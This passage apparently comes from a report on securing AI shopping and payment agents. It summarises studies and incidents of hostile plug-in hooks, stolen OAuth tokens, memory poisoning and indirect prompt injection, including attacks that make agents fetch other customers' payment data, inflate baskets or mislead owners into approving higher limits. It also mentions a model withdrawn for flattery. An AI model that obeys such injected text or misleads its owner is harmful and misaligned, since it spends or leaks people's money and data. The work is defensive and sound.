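The model can still affect whether a hook runs. A hook set to run before a tool call won't run if the model doesn't call a tool. This probably explains why changing the model changed the attack's success rate in some harnesses. In OpenHarness, the attack succeeded in 62.5% of runs with GitHub Copilot and 85.0% with Kimi-K2.6. In Codex CLI, changing the model made no difference.

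The main experiment tested 40 attack cases on 25 combinations of harness and model, for a total of 1,000 runs. An attack counted as successful only if a separate check confirmed every intended effect. Attacks succeeded in 770 runs and partly succeeded in another 34. All seven harnesses were vulnerable, with attack success rates from 52.5% for Claude Code to 92.5% for Hermes.

Success rates also varied with the attacker's aim. On average across the harnesses, attempts to collect credentials succeeded 85.0% of the time. Attempts to alter a tool's output before the model read it, which could change the prices the shop's agent sees, succeeded 71.4% of the time. Attempts to let an outsider control the computer remotely succeeded only 41.7% of the time, partly because network restrictions interfered. Restricting what a program can reach is therefore useful even after the attacker's code has started.

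A smaller experiment tested how much difference it makes when the model has to cooperate. The researchers took 50 attacks from an existing collection of malicious MCP tool descriptions and ran each in two forms, using Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

- In one form, a hook carried out the harmful action directly. This succeeded in 46 of 50 cases, or 92.0%.
- In the other, a hook placed the malicious description in the text that the model read, and the model had to choose the harmful action. This succeeded in 28 of 50 cases, or 56.0%.

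The model's good judgement explains at most part of the gap. In 12 of the 22 failures, the hook never started, so the model had nothing to judge. In the 38 cases where it did start, the malicious description succeeded 74% of the time. A model that resists injection better could lower that figure considerably, but would do little to lower the 92.0%.

Scanning the files before installation gave only partial protection. The researchers tested three scanners on 40 malicious packages and 40 harmless ones. Microsoft Defender, a general antivirus program, detected none of the malicious packages. Semgrep, which searches code for suspicious patterns, detected 19 with five general rules. A checker the researchers wrote for hooks detected 20. Together, the three scanners detected 21, only one more than the hook checker alone, because Semgrep and the hook checker mostly found the same packages. They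 missed the other 19 (47.5%). No scanner flagged a harmless package, though the harmless ones were simple, artificial examples. Tools that watch a program while it runs might do better, but the experiment didn't include any.

These were laboratory tests with invented files and credentials. The overall success rate of 77.0% applies only if the operator has installed the plug-in and accepted the update, so it is not the chance that a given plug-in will attack the shop. Li, Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to the makers of the affected harnesses and were waiting for replies when they published.

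Their most promising remedy is for the harness to request approval for every new or changed hook. They calculate that the attack's success rate would fall from 92.0% to zero if new hooks couldn't inherit a plug-in's earlier approval. They inferred the zero from the design rather than measuring it. An operator who approves every update without reading the request would still let the attacker in.

### Stolen access tokens

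A thief who has the right token doesn't need to hijack the agent. Many services connect through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in a customer's account at another without knowing the password. The customer approves the connection once, and the first service receives a token that it presents each time it uses the account. The shop's operator might hold these tokens for the bookkeeping systems of thousands of shops.

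The theft of tokens from Salesloft in 2025 shows how far the damage can spread. Salesloft sells a website chatbot called Drift, whose name has nothing to do with behavioural drift. Many companies had connected the chatbot to Salesforce, where they keep records about their customers. Salesloft's *Trust Center* and Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, give the main events:

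- **March to June 2025:** The attacker got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, where the company kept its code. The attacker downloaded files and added a guest user.
- **Afterwards:** The attacker entered Drift's cloud computing account and took the OAuth tokens that customers had granted.
- **8 to 18 August:** Using the tokens, the attacker exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and other access keys.
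- **20 August:** Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens.
- **28 August:** Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for other connections. On 9 August, the attacker had used some of them to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

The theft affected up to 700 Salesloft customers, according to CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations*. The attacker did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's own platform. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that customers who switched on Drift were also trusting Salesloft's cloud, though most of them probably saw only an approved app. Similarly, a shop that connects its agent to its bookkeeping has to trust every company that stores the token.

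The attacker's requests to Salesforce carried valid tokens, but there were other signs of the theft. Drift's real traffic came from a known set of internet addresses, so Salesloft told its partners to treat any successful connection from another address as suspect. Address lists work well for one company with fixed servers, though they are a poor way to recognise unfamiliar agents on rented computers. Some requests also gave unusual software names in the User-Agent header. The attacker deleted records of the data searches, but the logs survived.

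The intruder didn't have to manipulate a chatbot, so the case is evidence about stored tokens and has little bearing on language models. It matters for payments because anyone with a copy of an ordinary token can use it, whereas a copied AP2 mandate is useless without the agent's private key. An operator could list every token that the agent and its suppliers hold, note what each one permits, and replace the most powerful with credentials tied to a key.

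### Poisoned memory

An agent that saves what it learns can carry an attack from one session to the next. Suppose the shop's agent receives a message, apparently from its supplier Beans Direct, giving a new bank account number. No payment is due that day, so the agent saves the number. Three weeks later, it retrieves the number and pays a genuine invoice into the wrong account. The message may be gone by then, and the conversation in which the agent makes the payment contains nothing suspicious.

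Mao and colleagues describe three forms of this attack. In the simplest, the attacker plants a false statement through any channel that the agent records. The second exploits the way many agents search their memories, which is to retrieve entries close in meaning to the current question. An attacker can word an entry so that it comes up whenever the agent considers a certain purchase. In the third, the attacker exploits an outdated entry, such as an old spending rule, and needs no false statement.

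They recommend that the harness record the source and time of every entry, reject entries from untrusted sources and set expiry dates. For the shop, the result might look like this:

```
Beans Direct, account ending 4471
    source: typed by the owner, 3 March

Beans Direct, account ending 9902
    source: email from an unverified sender, 18 May
```

With these labels, the harness can prevent the loss by accepting bank details only from the owner. Without them, the model has two account numbers and may well use the newer one. Labels are less effective against vague entries such as "Beans Direct has been very reliable", which could come from many sources and still influence a purchase. Mao and colleagues explain how these attacks work but don't measure how often they succeed against purchasing agents.

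### Instructions in pages, messages and offers

The remaining way to hijack an agent, prompt injection, requires no access to its software. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the user is the attacker, from indirect injection, where the attack is in outside material that the agent reads. Purchasing agents mostly face the indirect kind, because sellers write the product pages. An attacker can hide the injected text in a part of the page that the browser doesn't display, so an owner who checks the page may see nothing wrong.

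An agent may be hijacked without visiting a web page. In mid-2025, a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot assistant let a specially written email make the assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. An agent that reads suppliers' emails is open to the same type of attack.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, tested sellers' tricks in a simulated market. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with sellers' agents and made simulated payments. Some sellers' descriptions included false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or commands aimed at the customers' agents.

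The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tricks. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but under the stronger type of injection, dishonest restaurants received an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injection often redirected every payment to the dishonest seller. These models are now old, so the exact results are weak evidence about the agents on sale today. But the trap tasks in the payment benchmark described earlier show that models still differ widely.

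The study also found a weakness that sellers could exploit without deception. When several sellers made offers, the customer's agent accepted the first one 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and almost never chose the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted manipulation best, took the first offer every time in some tests. A supplier could therefore win the shop's business by replying first, even if its price was high. Asking the agent to search more widely might not help, because most models made worse purchases when given more search results. The harness could collect offers for ten minutes and sort them by price before passing them to the model.

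#### Strange arguments and repeated attempts

Obvious commands are the easiest attacks to train against. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues looked for arguments that a person would laugh at but an agent might accept. They used a language model to generate about 30,000 negotiating tactics from 2,500 Wikipedia articles. Some relied on imaginary treaties, and others on supposed mathematical limits in the buyer's payment software.

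The researchers tested these tactics in a small market for coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer valued it at $8, so any price in between benefited both. In 1,000 negotiations without the tactics, two GPT-5 agents never agreed on a price outside that range. When the buyer used the tactics, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed to sell below $4 in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5%, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 17.1%.

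A rate of 0.5% gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who finds a tactic that works can reuse it. The seller's agent was the victim in this market, so the wholesaler has as much reason to worry as the shop. A fixed minimum price in the wholesaler's harness would have prevented all these losses, whatever the model agreed to.

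#### Messages that spread and senders who are genuine

Agents that talk to each other can pass attacks to one another. Huang and colleagues report that in an earlier test, a single malicious message spread through more than 100 agents and circulated for over twelve minutes, even with GPT-5. The wholesaler's agent might therefore receive an attack from the shop's real agent, which had received it from somebody else. Mao and colleagues recommend labelling text from other agents and cleaning it more strictly than the owner's instructions.

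Checking the sender's identity doesn't remove the danger, because genuine companies have also sent prompt injections. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts that asked for data from the user's computer and the agents' operating instructions. The company called this part of its anti-abuse measures and said in December that it would stop. An agent that obeyed would have disclosed its owner's information to a company the owner had merely chosen to deal with, even if the company had good reasons to investigate automated visitors. The harness should treat text from an approved supplier as information about products and prices, never as permission to do something new.

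### How a fault in one layer becomes a loss in another

A hijacking usually begins in one part of the system and costs money in another. In the $480 coffee order described earlier, every check after the model works correctly, but none of them tests whether the owner wanted the coffee.

Mao and colleagues searched systematically for routes by which an agent can be hijacked. They divided agent commerce into layers, such as reasoning, tools, custody of keys and settlement. For each pair, they asked whether a fault in one layer could bypass the other's defences and cause harm there. They identified twelve routes and listed the works that directly support each.

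| Route | What happens | Direct sources |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to transaction | Injected text leads the agent to sign a payment | 3 |
| Tool to reasoning | False data from a tool leads to a bad decision | 3 |
| Tool to transaction | A tool changes the payment after a sound decision | 3 |
| Supply to integrity | A plug-in with a hidden function alters transactions | 2 |
| Agent to market | Another agent exploits the model's biases in a negotiation | 2 |
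| Oracle to position | Small errors in a price feed add up to a large loss | 2 |
| Collusion to escrow | Dishonest checkers release money held for a job | 2 |
| Prompt to key | Injected text gets around the protection of the signing key | 1 |
| Identity to market | Fake identities gain trust and manipulate a market together | 1 |
| Negotiation to compliance | Agents split payments to avoid reporting rules | 1 |
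| Model to authorisation | A hidden trigger in the model defeats a spending check | 1 |
| Regulation to integrity | A gap in the rules lets criminals launder money | 1 |

They consider the first four the most immediate risks because these turn public text, tools or software components directly into authorised payments. They call the last two speculative, and in one place also call collusion to escrow speculative. By their own count, prompt to key, identity to market, and negotiation to compliance are no better supported than the last two, with only one direct source each.

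Even the higher counts should be read with care. The same work by Acharya is counted as direct evidence for three routes, and the two sources for collusion to escrow are designers' descriptions of their own payment systems, not reports of actual attacks. The evidence for hostile plug-ins is stronger than the table shows, because the postmark-mcp case and the experiments with hooks add to it. The operator of the shop's agent should deal with the first four routes before spending much time on the rest.

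### Demonstrated attacks and recorded losses

Attackers have already harmed companies through agent connectors and plug-ins, but most of the recorded harm involves data and access. Attackers took control of projects belonging to Mittwald's customers, and stole business records from Salesloft's customers and private emails from users of postmark-mcp. The published accounts don't report how much money, if any, the attackers later stole using what they had taken.

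The clearest examples of agents handing money to an attacker come from simulations. The OECD's AI incident monitor did not class the Microsoft market study as an incident or even a hazard, because nobody had suffered harm (*Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities*, 2025). Huang and colleagues recount one small exception that involved real goods. Wall Street Journal journalists used invented reasons and fake documents to persuade an AI agent running a vending machine to give away snacks and accept deals at a loss.

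The shortage of recorded thefts is only mildly reassuring. An order from a hijacked agent has a valid signature, so the bank and the wholesaler would probably record it as an ordinary purchase. The owner might notice too much coffee in the storeroom and blame the model for a poor decision. To tell a hijacking from a poor decision, the operator would need to have kept the text the agent read before ordering and a list of the plug-ins and hooks active at the time.

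## Limiting what a hijacked agent can spend or sign

An attack may get through however carefully the operator inspects the shop's agent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats preventing prompt injection as infeasible and tells designers to regard every agent as a potential attacker. The owner and the operator therefore have to decide in advance how much a hijacked agent could lose.

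### Narrowing the agent's authority

The simplest protection is to limit how much the agent can lose. An ordinary card number works at almost any shop until someone cancels it, but Mastercard, for example, can limit its agentic payment tokens to one merchant. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) proposes a narrower token that works once, for one basket at one merchant, and then expires. A thief who copied the token for the shop's $180 coffee order couldn't spend it elsewhere or on a different basket.

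A narrow token protects the shop only if the company that issues it checks who is requesting it. On Aviv and colleagues' testbed, a payment company kept many merchants' tokens in one store without recording which merchant each token belonged to. A small merchant collected transaction references during its own sales, sent them back to the company and received a token belonging to a rival's customer. The company could have prevented this by recording each token's merchant and refusing requests from anyone else.

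A credential should also expire quickly. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandates in the documentation last one hour. An hour is plenty for ordering coffee, but an agent waiting for a price to fall might need a mandate that lasts for weeks, and a hijacker could use it until it expired.

When an agent makes many tiny purchases, such as paid data requests, a deposit can limit its spending. Mao and colleagues describe the Machine Payments Protocol, by the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, which lets an agent open a session backed by money in escrow and sign small vouchers against that money. If the agent can't top up the deposit itself, a hijacker can take no more than what is left in it.

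### Setting the spending cap

If the shop's $500 daily limit resets at midnight, a thief can spend twice that amount within minutes. Someone who steals the credential on Monday evening can spend $500 at 11:55 pm and another $500 at 12:05 am.

A rolling window closes this gap:

```
spent = total of all payments in the last 24 hours
if spent + new payment <= $500:
    approve the payment and record it
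else:
    refuse it
```

At 12:05 am the software still counts the $500 from ten minutes earlier, so it refuses the second payment. If the agent has already bought $180 of coffee that day, the thief can take only $320.

The window sometimes delays legitimate orders. A shop that spends $400 at 5 pm on Monday can't spend another $400 until 5 pm on Tuesday. The window also does little to stop a thief who comes back every day, so the credential also needs an expiry date or a limit on total spending.

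As with nonces, the software must check and record each payment in a single step, or two payments of $300 that arrive together could both go through. The payment company should keep the count, because a counter in the harness would miss payments a thief made from another computer.

AP2 relies partly on the agent to limit what it signs. An agent must not sign a second order under the same one-off mandate unless it has a receipt rejecting the first. Payment companies may refuse overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to. Since a hijacked agent may break this rule, the owner should prefer a payment company that enforces it.

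### What the owner signs and what others can check

AP2 works differently depending on whether the owner is present. The $180 coffee order described earlier used the mode for an absent owner. In that mode, the owner approves "open" mandates containing limits, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular basket. If the owner is present, they approve the exact purchase on a screen showing the final items and price.

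| Record | Signer if the owner is present | Signer if the owner is away | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket and price | Merchant | Merchant | Merchant |
| Limits on what to buy | None needed | Owner | Merchant |
| Limits on payment | None needed | Owner | Payment companies |
| Final order | Owner | Agent | Merchant |
| Final payment | Owner | Agent | Payment companies |

The owner may sign with their own digital credential, perhaps one issued by a bank. AP2 also allows the operator to sign with its own key after the owner taps "approve". Everyone else then has to trust the operator, and an attacker who could use that key could create mandates no owner had seen. AP2 requires operators to keep the key out of the agent's reach.

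The wholesaler can check that the order matches the basket it signed, that the agent holds the key named by the owner, and that the items fit the owner's limits. The payment companies check the amount, the payee and the card or account. To protect the customer's privacy, they normally receive only a digest of the basket, so they can't tell whether the $180 bought coffee or gift cards. The customer's bank may receive a signal that an agent is involved, and it can demand an extra check from the customer. UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol that AP2 is designed to work with, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

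Under this division, only the merchant has to check the limits on items, so a dishonest merchant could ignore them. The payment companies would still enforce the limits on amount and payee, and the owner could use the signed records in a dispute.

Here is what the owner might approve before going home, in simplified form:

```
Buy:    20 bags of espresso beans
From:   wholesaler.example
Pay:    at most $200, to wholesaler.example
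Agent:  the public key of the shop's agent
Ends:   6 pm tomorrow
```

These limits would block the hijacked agent's $480 order. They would also block some sensible orders, because AP2's standard limit on items requires an exact quantity. If six bags were still on the shelf, the agent couldn't order 14 instead of 20. The owner could limit only the payee and the amount, but then a hijacker could also change the items and quantities.

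The $500 daily cap is harder to express. AP2 can limit each payment, the total for a whole mandate, and how often the agent may pay. A "daily" mandate with a $500 maximum allows one payment a day, so the agent couldn't buy coffee in the morning and milk in the afternoon. The owner could instead sign a new $500 budget every morning, which is safer but tedious. AP2 lets companies define new kinds of limit, including a rolling window, but these work only if the companies that check the mandate support them.

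Programmers could also confuse the units. AP2's documentation defines the limit on each payment in cents, although its example uses 100.50. The budget is a decimal number, apparently in dollars. A programmer who assumed cents and entered 50000 for a $500 budget might authorise $50,000.

### Tests of attacks on AP2

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested an agent built on the first version of AP2 and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it for outdoor basketball shoes and ran each condition ten times. Without an attack, the agent ranked suitable shoes first. When a seller's description contained a hidden instruction to rank its product first, the agent obeyed in all ten runs. In another ten runs, a malicious user tried to obtain someone else's data and succeeded twice. Ten runs of one task can show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work elsewhere.

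Louck and colleagues ran a larger test on the sample software for version 0.2. The attacker was a seller who could write anything in a product description but couldn't forge signatures.

| Attack | Example for the shop | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | The description tells the agent to fetch another customer's payment methods as well | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Branded Whisper | The description tells the agent to add an extra item or raise the price | 28 of 50 (56%) |
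| Selection Whisper | The description claims that the $9 beans are discontinued and the $14 beans have replaced them | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

Vault Whisper works because the agent looks up payment methods before any mandate exists, and the sample software lets the agent choose whose methods to look up. Louck and colleagues' single-use token removes that choice, because the agent can request a token only for the logged-in customer.

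These rates are closer to a worst case than an average. The researchers rewrote their attacks over several rounds, and Vault Whisper's success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90%. They used small, inexpensive Gemini models, the sample software's defaults. The software ran in the mode where a user confirms the basket, but no real people took part, so the results don't show how many bad baskets a customer would have refused.

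Selection Whisper is the hardest of the three to block because it contains no command. The agent reads a false statement, reasons correctly from it and buys a real product at its listed price. The success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 Google models. It was 41.1% with GPT-5.5 and 1.2% with Claude Opus 5, which tended to check the claim with the seller or suggest another product.

Louck and colleagues conclude that a purchaser can't buy resistance to attack, because it doesn't correlate with a model's vendor, price or capability. This is a fair warning to the maintainers of AP2, who don't choose their partners' models, but it is too pessimistic for the shop's operator, who can test several models and pick one that resists.

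Whether an assistant believes a false claim also depends on how the text reaches it. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched the same sentence from a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. A purchasing agent gets most of its information by fetching pages, so a test that only pastes attacks into a chat could make the agent look much safer than it is.

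#### How much the limits help

AP2's documentation argues that even if an agent chooses badly, its limits keep the worst case "strictly bounded". Louck and colleagues checked this by applying two of the limits, a list of approved payees and a maximum amount, to successful attacks on 27 models:

- The payee list blocked all 634 attempts to redirect a payment.
- A maximum set at the expected price blocked all 534 inflated prices.
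- The same maximum blocked none of the 597 attacks that added an item without changing the total.
- A tight maximum blocked all 567 attempts to sell a more expensive product, but a generous one let them through.

The limit therefore caps losses, but the owner has to set it. If a shop allows $500 for an order that normally costs $180, a dishonest seller can overcharge the shop by up to $320.

The software must also use the right version of AP2. In another of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, an attacker offered the agent an address with the letter "l" replaced by the digit "1". The agent didn't compare the address exactly and fell back to version 0.1, which lacks the newer protection against reused mandates. An agent can avoid this by requiring an exact match and refusing to trade without one.

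### When the agent misleads the owner before the signature

A mandate protects what the owner approved, but the agent writes the first draft. Aviv and colleagues show how a seller can exploit this with a user who wants a camera for no more than $50:

1. The operator has loosened the instructions of a sub-agent that compares draft mandates with the user's request. It used to report every higher limit, but now it accepts those that seem justified.
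2. The seller's terms claim that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom" at checkout.
3. The seller's price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and doesn't name a payee.
4. The agent drafts a mandate for up to $80 with no restriction on who receives the money. The sub-agent raises no warning.
5. The approval screen presents the $80 limit as headroom, and the user approves it.
6. The seller charges $80 for the same camera, and the agent signs the order.

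Every signature is valid, and the payment stays within the limit. More checks after step 5 wouldn't help, because the record of what the user wanted is already wrong.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary software compare the draft with the user's original limit and reject the draft if its limit is higher. The approval screen should also show the exact maximum and state clearly if the mandate allows payment to anyone. The comparison only works if the original $50 is stored where the model can't change it, such as in a form the user fills in. The demonstration shows the attack is possible, but Aviv and colleagues don't report how often it succeeds or how many real users would notice the $80.

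### Separating planning from reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) keeps a seller's text out of the agent's planning by dividing the work between two models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes them as a planner, which receives the owner's request and writes the plan, and a reader, which processes outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before each action.

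For the shop, the planner might write this program before anyone opens the catalogue:

```
stock = count_stock("espresso beans")
page  = fetch("wholesaler.example/espresso")
price = reader("What is the price per bag?", page)
if price <= 10:
    order("wholesaler.example", "espresso beans", 20 - stock)
```

If the page contains an instruction for purchasing agents to buy the most expensive brand, only the reader receives it, and the reader can't place an order. The program has already fixed the supplier and the number of orders, so the attacker can't change either. The attacker can still make the reader report a false price, which affects whether the order goes ahead. Rules about where data may come from, like the earlier one for bank details, can limit the damage.

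CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents that use tools. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls CaMeL's task performance comparable, but Louck and colleagues say it lowered the share of tasks completed by several percentage points.

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator had to get job applicants' information from a database agent, then ask a notification agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

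The database agent and the coordinator safely handled the planted text as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planner therefore read the attacker's instruction and added the email to its plan. A shop that uses one agent to read catalogues and another to place orders could turn a seller's text into an instruction in the same way.

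Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. They tested it with five models:

| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | Baseline |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | Several points lower in tests of single agents |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | Lower, but only modestly for the strongest models |

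Protecting each agent separately already removed about 98% of the successful attacks. The remaining 0.2% may understate the danger, because an attacker who knew how the agents were connected could target the gap between them. In a separate test based on an earlier attack, ordinary CaMeL blocked it in all five trials, and the system still answered every normal query correctly.

The guarantee covers the plan but not the truth of the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any of CaMeL's optional rules about data. If the plan has the reader choose the best beans, the false claim that the $9 beans are discontinued would probably still succeed, because the reader would report it as fact.

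### Fixed rules and isolated plug-ins

Ordinary software can catch many bad orders without interpreting any text. Louck and colleagues' defence saves a copy of the listing when the agent first displays it. It later rejects a basket if an item wasn't in the listing, a price has changed, the quantity is higher than requested or the total doesn't add up. In their tests, these checks and a few related ones stopped every type of altered basket and raised no false alarms.

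The researchers also built a scanner that looks for suspicious wording, and it did much worse. It wrongly flagged 12% of harmless cases in a demanding test, and attackers who could rewrite their text after each rejection got 79% of their Branded Whisper instructions past it. Comparing the charge with the listed price is harder to evade, because a seller can't make a $401 charge match a $349 listing by rewording a command. The researchers were testing their own design, but another team could easily repeat the comparison because it is simple arithmetic.

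Fixed rules are also cheap to run. Louck and colleagues ran their checks, which need no language model, on a laptop. They estimate that one alternative, which uses a model to judge each action, costs about a dollar per thousand requests. That is negligible for a $180 coffee order, but it would double the cost of a data request priced at a tenth of a cent.

Neither these rules nor CaMeL can contain a malicious plug-in that runs its own code on the operator's computer. The operator can run each plug-in in a separate environment, with no access to the signing key and only the network connections it needs. AP2's documentation suggests keeping the agent's key behind ordinary software that checks every closed mandate before signing it. A hijacked model could then request a signature on a bad mandate but couldn't sign it itself.

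Plug-ins also need protection from each other. In one of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, a shop and its competitor used the same payment platform with a shared set of tools. The competitor added a price tool with a name very close to the real one, and some requests went to it by mistake. It returned correct prices, so nobody noticed, but it also collected details of live transactions. The competitor then used those details to call tools meant only for the payment company. The platform could have prevented this by tying each tool name to one server and checking the caller's role on every request.

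### When to ask the owner

Some bad purchases pass every automatic check, and only the owner can recognise them. But if the owner has to approve every order, the agent saves little time. People may also stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Suppose one order in 1,000 is an attack. If the agent asks the owner to approve every order, the owner sees 999 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Asking about every attack but only 5% of honest orders would cut the harmless requests to about 50. This narrower rule could protect the shop better if the owner reads each request more carefully when there are fewer of them.

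Louck and colleagues tested a rule that requires confirmation when the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one. It flagged all 68 successful Selection Whisper attacks in the test, but all of those attacks promoted a more expensive product, which is what the rule checks for. The rule also interrupted all 16 honest requests for a premium product where the user hadn't stated a budget, and none of the eight where the user had.

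They argue that stating a budget removes the interruptions without weakening the protection, but that can be true only if the budget is tight. The rule, as they describe it, allows any purchase within the budget, so a shop with a $500 budget would get no warning if the agent paid $280 for beans that should have cost $180. They counted requests but didn't test how people would respond to them, so the experiment provides no evidence about approval fatigue.

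For the shop, a reasonable policy would be to ask the owner about:

- a payee the shop has never paid before
- a change in a supplier's bank details
- any order above $200
- a price more than 10% above the last one the owner approved.

The normal coffee order would go through without a question, but switching from $9 to $14 beans would trigger one. Each new price should be compared with the last price the owner approved, not the last price paid. Otherwise a seller could raise the price by 9% on each order and never trigger a question.

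Ordinary software should write the approval request, because a hijacked agent would describe the purchase in the attacker's favour. A request that reads "Espresso beans: $14 a bag, last approved at $9" is more useful to the owner than the seller's story about a replacement product. The proof that the owner answered must also come from outside the agent. In AP2's sample software, the agent fills in a field of risk information that payment companies may rely on. Aviv and colleagues show that a fraudster with a stolen card could use this field to claim that the cardholder had already passed an extra check.

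Under AP2, a merchant or payment company can also return an error that requires the owner to approve the exact basket. This is useful when an order is ambiguous, but the purchase has to wait for the owner, and the beans may sell out if the owner is asleep.

### Comparing the measures

The shop should start with a rolling cap, a short list of approved payees and a low limit on each order, because these work even if the model has been deceived. Separating the planner from the reader takes more work and makes most sense for an agent that reads many unfamiliar pages.

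| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use token for one merchant | Use of a stolen token elsewhere | A bad order from that merchant | A new token for every purchase |
| Rolling spending cap | Large, fast losses | Small losses and slow theft | Delays after a busy day |
| AP2 mandate with tight limits | Unapproved payees and excessive amounts | Bad choices within the limits, and limits the owner was tricked into approving | Time to set the limits, and less freedom for the agent |
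| Comparing the basket with the listing | Added items and changed prices | False claims in the listing itself | Little computing time, but the software needs a saved copy of each listing |
| Separate planner and reader | Commands hidden in outside text | False facts and malicious plug-in code | Some unfinished tasks, especially with weaker models |
| Isolated plug-ins | Theft of keys and interference with other tools | False data from the plug-in | Set-up and maintenance |
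| Confirmation by the owner | Unusual purchases that the owner recognises as wrong | Requests approved without reading, and attacks that trigger no request | Delay, attention and some of the agent's convenience |

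## Testing whether an agent's behaviour has changed

The shop's $500 limit stays in force when its agent gets a new model, but it doesn't ensure that the agent still buys sensibly within the limit, so the operator has to test for that. Behaviour can drift for at least five reasons, and some leave more evidence than others. In the table, "provider" means the company that runs the model and answers the operator's requests.

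| Cause of drift | Example at the shop | Where the operator can look |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The operator switches to a newer, cheaper model | The operator's own records |
| Unannounced change by the provider | The provider alters the model and keeps its name | Often only the agent's behaviour |
| Edited instructions | Someone rewrites the prompt or a skill file, which explains how to do a particular job | The file's history |
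| Accumulated memory | A year of notes makes the agent favour one supplier | The memory store |
| Other agents | The agent reads that another agent broke a rule and got away with it | Messages and shared records |

### How purchases change with the model

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to test what agents choose. The agent saw eight products in two rows of four, in random positions, and picked one for a typical customer. During the research, Google replaced a preview of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model with the official release, so the team repeated part of the experiment with the same products.

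The Fitbit Versa watch lost 25.1 percentage points of market share, and a Kenmore product lost 25.6. The toilet paper chosen most often changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The effect of a product's position also reversed. Being in the top row rather than the bottom row had multiplied a product's odds of selection by 0.93, but with the new model it multiplied them by 1.80.

A wholesaler could therefore lose a quarter of its sales to agents overnight without changing its prices or products. The customers wouldn't necessarily be worse off, because several of the eight products might suit them equally well. In separate tests with one right answer, such as picking the cheapest of several identical products, newer models generally made fewer mistakes. The models tested are now old. The agents also had only a generic instruction, so an agent with a precise shopping list would probably change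 less.

Other traits also change between model generations. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compared models from seven families with their predecessors and found the older ones more risk-averse. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) repeated a 2024 study with newer models, which rated an algorithm above a human expert more often than the older models had. Neither study tested purchasing, but both traits could affect whether an agent tries an unknown supplier or believes another agent's advice.

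Even a change of settings can alter an agent's behaviour. In 7,000 simulated shopping sessions with five models, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that a listing's position affected choices mainly when the models used less reasoning. An operator who reduces reasoning to save money may therefore change what the agent buys.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Chen, Zaharia and Zou showed in an early study that a model could change while keeping its name. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in how they solved mathematics problems, wrote code and answered sensitive questions. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it made the model too flattering.

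Many providers now offer dated versions of their models, which are supposed to stay the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested one of them, GPT-4.1 of 14 April 2025, on decisions about investing in start-ups. The test kept the business proposal the same and varied the founder's name and university. In September 2025 the model gave founders from elite universities more money, by 0.47 standard deviations. A year later the gap was 0.37, and a preference for French names over White American ones, originally 0.30 standard deviations, had disappeared.

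Facchini repeated the test five weeks later to see how much the results varied over a short period. The gap for elite universities moved only from 0.37 to 0.38, about a tenth of the change over the year. Taken together, the nine effects had changed significantly (*p* = 0.005), though no single change passed the strictest test. The evidence that the model changed is fairly good but not conclusive, partly because the 2025 records don't include the provider's label for the model that answered.

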